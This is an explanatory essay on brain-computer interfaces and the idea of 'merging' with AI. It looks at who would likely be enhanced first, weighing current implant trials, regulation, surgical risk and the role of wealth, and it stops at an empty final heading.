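# Who would be merged with AI first, and could they be trusted?

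## What does merging with AI mean, and why would it matter who goes first?

A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that records brain activity for a computer to act on, stimulates the brain, or does both. Doctors and researchers use BCIs mostly to treat illness and compensate for injury. Some technologists expect artificial intelligence to surpass human abilities, and propose that people keep up by joining their brains to it. People in Silicon Valley call this "the merge". Its two best-known advocates are Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and Elon Musk, who founded Neuralink, a maker of brain implants.

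Nobody has merged with an AI, and possibly nobody ever will. If it becomes possible, a few hundred or a few thousand people will go first. An army or an employer might choose them, or they might go first because they have money, access to a surgeon, or just the willingness to try. If the procedure made them far more capable than other people, everyone else would have reason to care about their character and aims.

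### Reading, writing and repair

Engineers used to define a BCI more narrowly. BNCI Horizon 2020, a European project that mapped the field, listed four conditions: the device had to measure brain activity directly, give the user feedback, work in real time, and respond to a mental task the user performed deliberately. A device that only stimulates the brain doesn't meet the first condition. *Brain-computer interface* (Jain, Raveendran and colleagues, 2026) quotes a newer definition for clinicians, which still starts from measurement but adds that the system may also deliver stimuli that change brain activity. This wider definition is more useful for discussing merging, because a merged person would need signals to travel both to and from the brain.

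In recording, often called reading, sensors pick up a signal, software cleans it and extracts the features that track what the user intends, and a trained model turns those features into a command. The user sees the result and adjusts. Ashlee Vance's LIFE magazine story *The Merge* describes Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive a Neuralink implant. An accident had left him paralysed from the neck down. Since January 2024, electrodes in his motor cortex, the part of the brain that directs movement, have let him move a cursor by thinking about where it should go.

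A device can also write to the brain, by stimulating it to change its activity. The review *Neural vs Neuromorphic Interfaces* gives two established examples, deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease and the cochlear implant, which provides a sense of sound to people with hearing loss. Some systems read and write at the same time. *Emerging Neural Recording and Neurostimulation Technologies Based on Brain–Computer Interface* highlights one in which paralysed people steered a robotic arm with signals from the motor cortex while stimulation gave them artificial sensation as feedback.

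A computer that only reads brain activity can learn something about what a person wants, but the person still has to see or hear its answer and can evaluate it before accepting it. If the computer could also write to the brain, its answer could take effect without that evaluation.

Implants also differ in purpose. Arbaugh's gives him back something he had lost. Elective enhancement is an intervention that raises a healthy person's abilities without treating an illness. *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement* (Gordon and Seth, 2024) uses the phrase "better than well" for this. UNESCO, whose 194 member states adopted a Recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025, draws the line in much the same place, at what is therapeutically necessary. The same device can fall on either side of that line, depending on its use. An implant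 that steadied the memory of an eighty-year-old with dementia would be treatment, while the same hardware in a healthy thirty-year-old might be enhancement or might make little difference. Moving a cursor by thought, for example, changes Arbaugh's life but would add little for someone with two working hands.

### How close is close enough?

Advocates of merging use the word for very different degrees of closeness, so it helps to lay them out along a scale.

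At the near end of the range, a person types a question to an AI on a screen, reads the answer and decides what to make of it. Altman's 2017 essay *The Merge* counted even this as merging. He thought the merge had already begun, because phones direct what people do and search engines shape what they think, and he said it might involve electrodes in the brain or just a close friendship with a chatbot. Musk has likewise called phones and computers a third layer of the mind, on top of the limbic system (roughly, emotions and drives) and the cortex (roughly, deliberate thought). *Humanity's Next Leap*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, starts the story earlier, with writing, and places earbuds that remix the sounds of the street a little further along.

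Next comes faster control by thought, with an implant or a wearable sensor replacing typing. Only the speed improves, because the AI still runs elsewhere and the person still frames the question and judges the answer.

At the far end the coupling changes how the person reasons. Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future (G-Rated Version)*, a very long explainer from 2017, contains a ladder that its author worked out with the technologist Ramez Naam, and the ladder shows roughly where the change sets in. It has four levels of access from a brain to information stored online:

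1. The person wants a fact, asks for it, and the text appears in the mind's eye. This is a search engine without the screen.
2. The person asks, and a second later simply knows, as if remembering.
3. The person knows the fact on wanting it, and can't tell whether it came from the network or from their own memory.
4. The person understands things they never studied. They could have opinions about the themes of *Moby-Dick* without having read it.

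Naam thought all four possible given enough time, though he expected the last to take very long, if it came at all.

From here on, "merging" means coupling a brain to an AI system so closely that the two think and act largely as one. A rough test, based on what Musk told Wait But Why, is whether the person would take the AI's solution to a problem as their own idea. A disagreement with the AI would feel like their own indecision.

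It is useful to keep the word "merging" for this end of the scale because, if using a phone counted, billions of people would have merged already and it would be too late to ask who goes first. The middle of the scale still matters, because someone with very fast control over powerful AI systems might gain much of the same advantage over other people while reasoning exactly as before. Some worries about advantage therefore apply even if the far end can't be reached.

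Merging with AI may not be possible. Gordon and Seth, a philosopher and a neuroscientist, doubt the more ambitious versions. Thought may have a maximum speed that no connection can raise, whatever its bandwidth. Holding two conversations at once would probably require reorganising the whole brain, and perhaps the body too. Memory has no single site that a stimulator could enhance. They grant that machine learning can find patterns in neural data that nobody understands, and that the brain adapts surprisingly well to crude artificial inputs, but they think this reduces the difficulty without coming close to removing it. These objections concern particular abilities and don't rule out a large but partial enhancement. Still, everything below about merged people assumes that someone solves these problems.

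### Why anyone would want this

Unless people destroy themselves first, Altman wrote, superhuman AI, genetic enhancement and brain-machine interfaces will all come, because science eventually does whatever physics allows. He also argued that two species fight when both want something only one can have, and that humans and AI would both want to be the dominant species. Merging would put them on the same side, and he called it "probably our best-case scenario". The alternative he could see was that humanity would serve as a bootloader, the small program that starts up a computer and then hands over to a bigger one, and afterwards fade out.

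He has continued to pursue the idea. In a 2025 essay reported by TechRadar, he wrote that "the merge happens slowly". Observer reported that in January 2026 he and several co-founders launched Merge Labs, a BCI company with $252 million in seed funding, some of it from OpenAI. Its stated aim is to eventually combine biological and artificial intelligence. His public language has become milder, however. The Nation (2026) compared his 2017 argument with a May 2026 post in which he said that OpenAI wants to build tools that "augment and elevate people", not entities that replace them.

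The weak step in the 2017 argument is the last one. Altman wanted a single team whose members all care about everyone else's well-being. A connection between a brain and a computer doesn't produce caring; someone would have to bring that about separately. And his first paragraph raises a difficulty that he never came back to, when he names a genetically enhanced species alongside AI as something that might surpass humanity. So altered humans can be the rival species as well. If a thousand people merge and eight billion don't, the argument from conflict applies to the thousand. (Perhaps with less force, since they would have parents and neighbours among the eight billion.)

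Musk's case rests on bandwidth, the rate at which information passes between a person and a machine. Typing on a phone with two thumbs is very slow. He told Wait But Why that if people can communicate with an AI only at that rate, it will become separate from them, and the more separate it is, the more likely it is to turn on them. With a fast enough connection, the AI would relate to the cortex as the cortex relates to the limbic system, as another part of the same person. His interviewer objected that a computer would still think vastly faster than the brain attached to it. Musk conceded that more bandwidth would not solve every problem but called it a step in the right direction, which is a much weaker claim than his original one.

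His second argument bears more directly on who goes first. In the interview reported in Axios' *Elon Musk*, he said that Neuralink's long-term aim was symbiosis with AI, which was meant to achieve a "democratization of intelligence" so that governments and large corporations would not monopolize it. He described to Wait But Why a future that billions of people, each joined to an AI, would decide together. On this view, merging guards against concentrated power because nobody could own all the AI if it were spread through the whole population.

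### Billions eventually, a few at first

That second argument works only if a great many people merge at about the same time. Musk made a similar point about control of AI in general, telling Wait But Why that there would be no problem if everyone came from the planet Krypton, but that a lone Superman with Hitler's personality would be a serious one. The blog's author then applied the idea to people with AI in their heads, arguing that if everyone is Superman, they keep each other in check.

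His account of how the technology would arrive looks quite different. CleanTechnica's *Our Future Will Be Controlled By “Combined Will Of The People Of Earth”*, whose title comes from his long-term hope, covers a presentation he gave in August 2020. At the same event he said that the device would be "quite expensive" at launch, with a later target price of a few thousand dollars, about what laser eye surgery costs, and that the first trials would involve a small number of patients with severe spinal cord injuries. This is consistent with his hope, since he expected the price to fall and the numbers to grow. But the risk of a lone Superman comes at the start of that process, before the safeguard is in place.

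The gap between the first people enhanced and everyone else could last more than twenty years. Suppose a thousand healthy people receive a large cognitive enhancement in the first year, and the number doubles every year after that, which would be fast for brain surgery. It would reach a million people after ten years and a billion after twenty, when most of humanity would still be without it. No one knows when the first year would be. Musk said in 2017 that people with no disability might be using the device in eight to ten years, if regulators allowed it. Naam, in the same piece, thought it might take fifty, and Merge Labs speaks of decades.

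Musk is not alone in passing over the gap. *Humanity's Next Leap* predicts that powers which sound extraordinary now will seem less so once everyone has them, and Altman wrote of "one team". *The Merge We're Not Ready For* (2026), a commentary from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), says that talk of going beyond the human nearly always assumes the whole species will go along, which it calls the "assumption of scale". This seems an accurate description of how advocates talk. The commentary also warns of people fusing into fewer and fewer beings, but that forecast is weak because its support comes mostly from novels.

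An advocate could reasonably reply that books and mobile phones also began as luxuries for a few, then spread without the early owners taking over the world. But a phone did little to help its first buyers stop other people from getting one, while an enhancement that made its owners much better at planning, persuading and inventing might. The reply therefore depends on whether such a head start would turn into lasting power.

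### Who they are, what it does to them, and what they can do to others

Suppose that twenty years from now, someone finds that enhanced people are more domineering than everyone else. That difference could have arisen in at least two ways, and an ordinary example shows how to tell them apart.

Suppose the regulars at a 6 a.m. exercise class have an average resting pulse of 60 beats a minute, while their neighbours average 70. If the regulars averaged 65 when they joined, and the neighbours haven't changed, the class accounts for five of the ten beats. The other five are a selection effect, a difference between a group and the general population that comes from how the group's members were picked. People who sign up for exercise at dawn tend to be fit already, and people who work nights or have a new baby tend not to come. Most of this was self-selection, since people chose whether to come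 forward, but the fee will also have affected who joined.

Likewise, the difference we observe between enhanced people and everyone else is the difference that existed beforehand plus whatever the enhancement changed. We therefore need to ask who goes first and how they already differ from other people, as well as what the enhancement does to their judgement, motives and concern for others. If domineering people tend to go first, choosing candidates differently would help, but it would help much less if the enhancement itself makes people domineering, because kind and modest candidates would change too.

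Another concern is position, meaning what enhanced people can do to everyone else and whether anyone can stop them. Position can be a problem even when the selection is fair and the device doesn't change anyone's character. If a lottery drew the first thousand people from all of humanity, they would be about as honest and as power-hungry as people generally are, but they would still have abilities that nobody around them could match or easily check. How much that matters depends partly on what they had to begin with. The same implant would put the head of a large company in a much more powerful position than a paralysed trial volunteer.

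## Who has a brain implant now, and how could a healthy person get one?

So far, the people with brain implants are patients. Surgeons have put deep brain stimulators into well over a hundred thousand people, but those devices don't let anyone operate a computer, and implants that do are far rarer. Neuralink, Synchron and Paradromics, three American companies testing long-term implants, have given them to a little over forty people in total. University researchers have implanted a few dozen more.

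### Forty-odd patients

Neuralink accounts for most of the forty. Reuters reported that it had 12 recipients in September 2025 and 21 participants by 28 January 2026. *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (Silverman) quotes a company figure of "30+" from late November 2026. The trials run in the United States, Canada, Britain and the United Arab Emirates, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), a dossier compiled from the company's own publications.

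Healthy people can't join Neuralink's first trial. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Precise Robotically IMplanted Brain-Computer InterfacE (PRIME)* lists the entry criteria, which specify "No Healthy Volunteers". Participants must have had severe quadriplegia for at least a year without improvement, because of a spinal cord injury or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that progressively destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. They must also be between 22 and 75, speak English, have a stable caregiver and expect to live at least another year. Smokers and people with a psychiatric disorder can't take part.

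Synchron's implant can be placed without opening the skull. Surgeons insert a mesh tube through the jugular vein and guide it to a blood vessel beside the part of the brain that controls movement. Ten people in the United States and Australia received the first version, according to Infobae's *Synchron, rival de Neuralink, frenó las pruebas de su implante cerebral* (2026). A few more had received the second by November 2026, when the company paused that trial because the lead carrying signals out of the implant was performing badly. Synchron said it had found no safety problem.

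Paradromics' first long-term participant received her implant later, in 2026, at the University of Michigan, and the company plans to follow her for six years. Until October, people had to live within four hours' drive of a participating hospital to join the trial, but Paradromics now has permission to recruit nationwide.

Precision Neuroscience reports a much larger number, but its implants are temporary. Its device is a thin film of electrodes that sits on the surface of the brain, and Precision Neuroscience (2026) counts more than 110 procedures at 18 institutions. The film may stay in place for at most thirty days and usually stays for much less. In a study of 70 of these patients, the company gathered a little over 180 hours of recordings, an average of about two and a half hours each. A permanent version is still in development.

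Chinese teams are also running trials. By March 2025, the Chinese Institute for Brain Research in Beijing and its partner company had implanted their Beinao-1 device in three patients. They planned ten more that year, so the Chinese total is probably higher now.

### Noland Arbaugh and the elites

In the weeks after Arbaugh's operation in January 2024, a number of the implant's electrode threads pulled out of his brain, and he lost speed and accuracy with the cursor. According to Neuralink, as reported in Popular Science's *Neuralink admits patient’s brain implant is partially ‘retracted’*, engineers then changed the software that interprets the signals, and his performance rose past its earlier level. The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* reports that he had recorded more than 9,000 hours with the device by October 2026, which is about nine hours a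 day since the operation. He has gone back to studying neuroscience, and he says on Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page that he found work through Neuralink.

His case suggests that the rich and powerful won't necessarily go first. A billionaire with working hands could not have joined PRIME. Most of the people who build the device haven't been able to get one either. According to a separate Tesla Mag article, Neuralink admits that none of the engineers writing its speech software has an implant, so they can't feel the difference between a good design and a bad one.

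But this evidence comes from trials of implants meant to restore lost function. Patients went first because only they stood to gain enough to justify the operation, and because the trial rules excluded everyone else. Both reasons would weaken if an implant offered a healthy person a substantial benefit. We can therefore infer little from these trials about who would get cognitive enhancement first, unless it arrives as a software update to implants patients already have. In that case, people like Arbaugh could be first again.

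### What the implants can do

People with brain implants mostly use them to move a cursor. Engineers measure how well they do this in bits per second, which combines speed and accuracy. Picking the right square from a grid of 1,024 conveys ten bits, because ten yes-or-no questions are enough to single out one square. Someone who does this once a second without mistakes sends about ten bits per second.

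According to Neuralink figures collected by Tesla Mag, an able-bodied person using a mouse averages 8 to 10 bits per second, and several participants have reached that range. The company has since announced a record of 11.32, which it says beats most able-bodied people, according to *Курсор научился «телепортироваться», скорость выше, чем у здоровых людей* (2026), a Russian-language news report. That speed is remarkable for someone who can't move their hands, but the company did the measuring and is comparing a record with an average. If the figures are right, the implant would give a healthy person one to three bits per second more than a mouse does.

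Some participants have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements, and others are regaining speech. News India Times' *She lost her voice* describes how an implant does this for the first Paradromics participant, a 68-year-old woman whose disease makes her words very hard to understand. When she tries to speak, more than 400 electrodes pick up the brain activity that would normally direct her mouth and larynx. Software matches this activity to phonemes, the sounds that make up words, and assembles them into words and sentences that a computer reads aloud.

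Neuralink has also connected an implant to an AI agent. One man who had lost his speech can think "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task, and Grok, the AI made by Musk's company xAI, carries it out on his computer. Neuralink presents this as an early example of what a faster link between brain and machine would allow. But it works like a voice assistant that takes thought commands instead of spoken ones, so it is a faster way to control a computer and still far from merging with an AI.

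Nobody has shown that any of these devices makes a healthy person think better, and there is little reason to expect it from the current designs. They record mainly from the brain areas that control movement, where a decision has already become an attempt to move a hand or say a word, so reading that attempt faster doesn't improve the decision.

### Getting from patients to healthy people

In the United States, a company that wants to test an unapproved implant on people needs an investigational device exemption from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The company usually starts with a small feasibility trial. A larger "pivotal" trial then tests whether the device is safe and effective enough to sell. If the results are good, the company applies for premarket approval, the FDA's permission to market a high-risk device.

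This takes years. Synchron was the first company to get an FDA exemption for a permanent BCI, and it implanted six Americans under that exemption, as MedTech Dive reported. In June 2026, Tech Times' *Synchron Brain Implant Targets 2026 Pivotal Trial for First FDA-Approved BCI* (2026) still reported that the company would start its pivotal trial that year, but the November pause has made that plan out of date. Neuralink now has permission for a pivotal trial, called LINK, which will test whether people with ALS can use the implant to live more independently, according to Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026). As Silverman notes, permission to run the trial isn't approval of the implant, and the company hasn't said how many people will take part or when the trial will finish.

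If the FDA approved a brain implant for one disease, a healthy person might be able to get it off-label, meaning for a purpose the FDA didn't approve. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act stops the FDA from interfering when a doctor uses a legally marketed device on a patient "for any condition or disease", but it's doubtful that wanting to be smarter counts as a condition. A surgeon who put an implant in a healthy person would also have to satisfy a hospital, an insurer and a state medical board, any of which might refuse.

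The larger obstacle is that a willing surgeon could do very little without Neuralink's help, because the implant requires the company's robot and software. The law also restricts companies from promoting unapproved uses. Surgeons could in principle already use Precision's film off-label, since the FDA cleared it in 2025, but a healthy person has no obvious reason to accept brain surgery for a sensor that has to come out within a month.

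It seems more likely that the definition of a suitable patient will gradually widen. The British version of Neuralink's trial already accepts people who have had a brain stem stroke or have certain other neurological conditions. The overview in TrialX's *GB-PRIME* also mentions people whose diagnosis may lead to paralysis, which could include some who still have partial use of their hands. Neuralink plans a trial for people with severe vision impairment. Paradromics says its platform will eventually support treatments for mental illness and "direct AI interaction". Someone who received an implant for depression might be physically fit and have a demanding job. If the device also gave them faster access to an AI, they would get treatment and enhancement in one operation, without any regulator having to approve an implant for a healthy person.

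A company could instead ask to run a trial in healthy volunteers. American rules don't forbid this, and healthy people already take part in early drug trials. But an ethics board has to agree, and the FDA can refuse if it has reason to believe that the expected benefits to participants and the importance of what researchers would learn don't outweigh the risks to participants. An implant might let a paralysed person work or talk with their family, but currently it would only let a healthy person move a cursor slightly faster. The case for a trial would be stronger if an implant for, say, memory loss improved memory even in patients with mild illness, since a company could then argue that healthy people would benefit too.

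Neuralink says it aims to implant a healthy person by 2030. Musk's 2017 forecast of eight to ten years runs out in 2027, which is a reason to treat this company target with caution. Contrary Research, which publishes company profiles for investors, describes the plan more loosely, saying Neuralink will explore voluntary implants for cognitive or physical enhancement once the technology has proved consistently safe. It seems possible that one healthy volunteer will receive an implant in a small study by 2030. It seems unlikely that healthy people will be able to buy one by then, given that LINK is only now starting and Paradromics will be following its first participant into 2032.

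### Going abroad, or avoiding surgery

Other countries have different rules. The European Union's Medical Device Regulation applies mainly to products with a medical purpose, but its Annex XVI adds a short list of products without one. The list covers equipment that stimulates the brain with electric currents or magnetic fields that penetrate the skull. It also covers products that surgeons insert to modify a person's anatomy, such as cosmetic implants. An enhancement implant that only recorded brain activity seems to fit neither description, so the EU's device rules might not apply to it. The surgeon would still have to follow national medical law.

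China's science ministry published ethics guidelines for BCI research in 2024. They favour repair but allow moderate exploration of enhancement, including devices that regulate attention or memory, if it is strictly regulated and the benefit is clear. The guidelines thus cautiously encourage enhancement research, but they don't permit anyone to sell an implant to healthy customers.

A determined person could look for a country with weaker oversight. The American neurologist Phil Kennedy did so in 2014, when a surgeon in Belize put electrodes into his healthy brain. But Kennedy had invented the electrodes himself. Most people would need a company to supply the device, and a company hoping for FDA approval has good reason to avoid a scandal abroad. Neuralink and Precision both work with Cleveland Clinic Abu Dhabi, but their stated purpose there, as in America, is to help people with severe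 paralysis.

A device that needed no surgery would remove most of these obstacles. The FDA generally leaves low-risk wellness products alone if they stay outside the body and their makers don't claim to treat a disease. Companies already sell headsets that read brain activity through the scalp, but the skull blurs the signals too much for them to rival an implant. Merge Labs, Altman's company, hopes to do better without putting anything into brain tissue. If it or anyone else succeeds, the first cohort could be a hundred thousand customers in a month, with or without a medical need.

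### Surgical risk and the number of surgeons

For now, anyone who wants a good signal from their brain needs an operation, and doctors know little about the implants' long-term risks. In *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, Tu (2026) reviewed the published evidence on devices in the brain, on its surface and in its veins. Studies report neurological and wound complications around the time of surgery, changes in the devices and their materials, and the loss of abilities that participants had come to depend on. The groups studied are small, some share participants, and long-term follow-up is incomplete. Tu concludes that no type of implanted BCI should yet count as generally safe.

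Neuralink says it has recorded no serious adverse events related to its device. This is encouraging, but too few people have the implant to show that such events are rare. Even if none of the 21 participants enrolled by January 2026 had one, the true rate could be as high as 13%, because at that rate a group of 21 would have no events about one time in twenty. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand, the company would need about 3,000 patients without a single event.

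A paralysed person might reasonably accept a risk that nobody can measure well, but a healthy person has more to lose and, so far, almost nothing to gain. If regulators want good evidence before they let healthy people take that risk, thousands of patients will probably have to get implants first. If regulators settle for less, the first healthy recipients will be people willing to risk their brains on very little data, who are unlikely to be typical.

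Surgeons' time also matters, but more for how quickly an enhancement spreads than for who gets it first. The first Paradromics implant took four hours. Neuralink's robot inserts the electrode threads, but placing the implant in the skull still requires surgery. If a team could do two such operations a day, 200 days a year, three teams could implant 1,200 people a year, so a shortage of neurosurgeons wouldn't hold back a first cohort of that size. Neuralink went from 12 implanted people to 21 in about four months, then took another ten months to pass 30. Trial permissions and recruitment probably explain that pace better than a lack of surgeons does.

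Reaching everyone else would be harder. If the number of enhanced people doubled every year from a thousand to a billion, as in the earlier example, surgeons would have to perform about 500 million operations in the last year. At 400 operations per team, that would take 1.25 million teams, and the world has roughly 50,000 neurosurgeons. Unless robots did nearly the whole operation or somebody invented a device that needs no surgery, the first people enhanced would keep their head start for much longer than twenty years.

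## Would wealth decide who is enhanced first?

No company sells brain implants to healthy people, so the price is unknown. Many people in rich countries could afford the price Musk eventually aims for, but the first versions would cost more. Judging by who gets other expensive medical procedures, the best guide for now, wealth would probably exclude most of humanity from the first cohort, meaning the first few hundred or few thousand people to receive a large cognitive enhancement. Wealth would matter much less in determining which of the tens of millions who could afford it were included.

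### When people pay for themselves

Denmark funds most health care through taxes, but people who want semaglutide (Wegovy) only to lose weight have to buy it themselves. *Association between socioeconomic factors and semaglutide use for weight loss* (Hasselbalch, Andrea and colleagues, 2025) covers who did so in 2023, using national records on 4.5 million adults without diabetes. Only 1.3% of the poorest quarter had bought it, compared with 3.6% of the richest, although obesity was twice as common among the poorest (26% against 13%, in a smaller sample). If only people with obesity took the drug, which isn't quite true, about 5% of those in the poorest quarter and 28% of those in the richest would have bought it. It cost roughly €80 a week, which is at least 16% of what anyone in the poorest quarter had to live on. Weight-loss operations didn't rise steadily with income as semaglutide purchases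 did, which suggests that having to pay matters, though fewer than 2,000 Danes had an operation that year.

Laser eye surgery and similar operations started with a wide gap in South Korea, and it then narrowed. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Recent trends of refractive surgery rate and detailed analysis of subjects*, analysed national surveys of 21,415 people aged 20 to 49. The share who had ever had an operation rose from 1.5% in 2008 to 12.4% in 2015. Meanwhile the odds ratio between the richest and poorest quarters fell from 5.2 to 2.4. (The odds are the number of people who had surgery divided by the number who didn't, and the ratio compares the odds in two groups.)

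The gap between rich and poor may have grown in percentage points even though the ratio shrank. Suppose 1% of the poorest quarter had had surgery at the start. A ratio of 5.2 then implies about 5% of the richest. If the poorest had reached 7% by the end, a ratio of 2.4 implies about 15% of the richest. The gap would have doubled from four points to eight. These percentages are illustrative, but they fit the overall totals.

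Polygenic embryo screening is newer and much more expensive. Couples create embryos through IVF, and a company adds up the effects of many genetic variants in each embryo to estimate its risk of various diseases. Some companies also predict height and IQ. Michigan Public's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026) reports that screening costs up to $50,000, plus thousands more for IVF, and that companies have so far served hundreds of prospective parents. A former president of the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics doubts that the predictions are accurate, especially for IQ. SHINE's *Embryo genetic screening is commercial, and for the rich*, a commentary from a Shanghai news site, describes the clients as overwhelmingly high-income, which is plausible given the price, even without a study.

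### When somebody else pays

Covering the cost of a treatment helps poorer people get it, but doesn't make access equal. *The Economics of Infertility* (Bögl, Moshfegh and colleagues, 2024) found that half as many couples in Sweden start IVF when insurance doesn't cover it, and that coverage makes the most difference to people with lower incomes. In France, IVF is free until a woman's 43rd birthday. *Strong social disparities in access to IVF/ICSI despite free cost of treatment* (Ben Messaoud, Guibert and colleagues, 2023) followed 20,240 French women who had not become pregnant on fertility drugs. Within two years of starting those drugs, about 38% of the women above the poverty line had gone on to IVF, but only 13% of those below it. Living far from a clinic made no clear difference. The insurance records don't show why women stopped. Some may have decided against IVF, but poorer women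 may also find it harder to take time off work or deal with specialists.

Needing a referral can limit access to treatment as much as having to pay for it. In Britain, the National Health Service provides cochlear implants. Swords, Ghedia and colleagues (2024) studied 6,171 adults at 36 hospitals whose hearing was poor enough to qualify for an implant assessment, in *Socioeconomic and ethnic disparities associated with access to cochlear implantation*. Staff had referred fewer than one in ten. When neighbourhoods were ranked by deprivation and divided into tenths, people in several of the middle tenths had about twice the odds of referral of people in the most deprived tenth.

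Access to deep brain stimulation varies with wealth, but it varies much more with race. *Disparities in deep brain stimulation surgery among insured elders with Parkinson disease* (Willis, Schootman and colleagues, 2014) studied more than 657,000 Americans with Parkinson's on Medicare, the public insurance that mainly serves older people. After adjustment for health and other factors, people in well-off neighbourhoods had 42% higher odds of getting a stimulator. Black patients had a fifth of the odds of white patients. Access is also unequal outside the United States. *A systematic review of health disparities research in deep brain stimulation surgery* (Memon, Gelman and colleagues, 2023) covered 18 studies, including one from Denmark's public system in which better-educated patients were more likely to get the operation.

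*Access to movement disorders care and advanced surgical therapies* reports the opposite result at one American hospital, where poorer patients were more likely to complete the surgery. The likely reason is that other doctors referred poorer patients to the hospital mainly when their disease was already complicated, while richer patients also came for routine care. This kind of selection effect is a reason not to read too much into any single clinic's figures.

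Even if a government gave away enhancement implants, the first people to get them would probably be better off than average, because better-off people would hear about the programme sooner and find it easier to complete the appointments.

### The closest comparison

Deep brain stimulation is the operation most similar to getting an enhancement implant, since it involves brain surgery, permanent hardware and years of follow-up. But its patients are ill, and insurers often pay for it. Laser eye surgery is elective and patients usually pay for it themselves, but it takes minutes, and surgeons had been doing it for nearly twenty years when the Korean surveys began.

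Embryo screening seems the best comparison for the first few thousand people to get implants. Its buyers may be healthy, and they spend tens of thousands of dollars on an invasive procedure in the hope of a benefit that many experts doubt. The comparison is imperfect because parents buy screening for a child, while an implant's buyer would be risking their own brain. Still, it shows that some people will pay a great deal for a possible gain in intelligence before the evidence is good. The Korean figures are a better guide to what would happen later, if implants became cheap and routine.

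### Who could pay $300,000?

Suppose an implant lasts five years and a buyer wants ten years of use. At invented prices, two devices at $80,000 each, two operations at $50,000 each and $40,000 of follow-up total $300,000. If nobody spends more than 30% of their wealth on it, a buyer needs at least $1 million in wealth.

The Swiss bank UBS estimated in its *Global Wealth Report 2025* that about 60 million adults, or 1.6% of those in the countries it covered, had at least $1 million after subtracting their debts. If the price fell by nine-tenths, a buyer would need $100,000, which about 690 million adults, or 18%, had. The number of possible buyers would therefore be more than eleven times as large.

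Both numbers overestimate how many people could pay from savings, because UBS counts houses and pensions, which people can't easily spend. Judging by income would lower the estimates further. Bögl and colleagues estimated that Swedish couples would pay at most a third of a year's disposable income for a course of IVF with about a 40% chance of a child. If people would spend the same share of their income on an implant, a buyer would need about $900,000 a year after tax at the higher price and $90,000 at the lower one.

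There would be far more rich people than early places. If a thousand people went first and 60 million could afford to, there would be 60,000 possible buyers for every place. Wealth would have excluded more than 98% of adults, but other factors would determine who among the 60 million went first. Most of them would probably not want brain surgery. A rich person could also buy a safer version later, and has a comfortable life to lose if the operation goes wrong.

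How the company sold the implants would matter too. If it auctioned the first thousand places, the winners might mostly be from among the world's three thousand or so billionaires. Wealth would matter less if the first healthy recipients joined a clinical trial instead, because American rules don't let a company charge participants more than it needs to recover its costs, and the company's doctors would choose whom to admit. An employer or an army might also pay for people who couldn't afford an implant themselves.

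### Would the first buyers keep getting further ahead?

People who worry about unequal enhancement often expect the early advantage to compound. Enhanced people would earn more, spend the extra money on the next version, and then earn more again. They would be several versions ahead by the time everyone else could afford the first.

The other side expects enhancement to spread as literacy and mobile phones did. The philosopher Allen Buchanan defends this view, arguing that many enhancements would make people more productive. Because this would benefit others too, he says, governments would have reason to spread enhancements as they spread schooling. A commenter on *The Practical Guide to Superbabies*, a post about embryo selection on the forum LessWrong, expects wealthy people to get access to reproductive technology first and innovation to then lower the price.

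The influence of wealth would depend heavily on how fast the price falls. If the price fell by 30% a year, it would reach a tenth of its starting level in six and a half years. At 10% a year, this would take 22 years. If a new version came out every five years, early buyers would get one upgrade before the price reached that level at the faster rate, and four at the slower rate.

Electronics can get cheaper at the faster rate, but surgery generally doesn't. In the example above, cutting the price of the devices by 90% and leaving everything else alone would only reduce the total from $300,000 to $156,000. Genetics offers a similar warning. SHINE puts the cost of sequencing a human genome at about $3 billion in 2003 and under $1,000 today, yet embryo screening can still cost $50,000. And the cheaper version of a product may leave out the enhancement. Herasight, one of the screening companies,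 has introduced a cheaper service that screens for disease but not IQ, which the same LessWrong commenter called a red flag. (He added that it mattered less if the company changed this soon.)

The size of the gain also matters. A large gain helps the rich pull ahead while the price is high, but helps everyone else catch up once the price falls. Suppose an implant costs $300,000 and raises earnings by 10%. Someone earning $200,000 a year would gain $20,000 a year and need 15 years to recover the cost, so the extra income couldn't fund an upgrade. If the implant raised earnings by 50%, they would recover the cost in three years and then have plenty left for an upgrade. Someone earning $50,000 would gain $25,000 a year, barely enough to cover the interest on a $300,000 loan at 8%, so the richer person's advantage would compound. But at a price of $30,000, the lower earner would recover the cost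 in little more than a year and could easily borrow the money.

The compounding argument also assumes that early users can upgrade. They can if most of the improvement comes through software, as it did when engineers restored Arbaugh's cursor control. But if each version needs new electrodes, they face another operation each time, perhaps in tissue scarred by the last set. In the worst case, the old hardware can't be removed safely and the new hardware won't work beside it, so people who waited would overtake the early users.

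The existing evidence on how technologies spread is mixed. In Sweden, the share of births that involved some form of assisted reproduction, including cheap fertility drugs, rose from 2% in 1995 to 10% in 2010, according to NBER's *Effects of Insurance Coverage on Infertility Treatments, Childbearing, and Wellbeing*. The Korean figures also support Buchanan, at least on the ratio between rich and poor. But cochlear implants fit his view badly. Companies have sold them since the 1980s, but *Conversations in Cochlear Implantation* estimates that fewer than 10% of the American adults who could benefit use one. In low-income countries, fewer than 1% of candidates can get one, according to *Equitable access to cochlear implants*. Uptake can be much higher where a health system makes an effort. Sorkin (2013), in *Access to cochlear implantation*, put it at 93% among eligible children in Flanders,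 compared with about 50% in the United States.

A phone is ready to use when it leaves the factory, but a cochlear implant requires a surgeon, a specialist team and usually someone other than the patient to pay for it. A surgical brain implant would have the same requirements. It would probably spread in countries that decided to pay for it, and very slowly elsewhere, whether or not governments have a duty to provide it. A compounding advantage is harder to predict, because it requires a large gain, a slow fall in price and implants that can be upgraded. If the gain were large, though, the price would quite likely fall slowly as long as the implant needed surgery.

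### What the public expects

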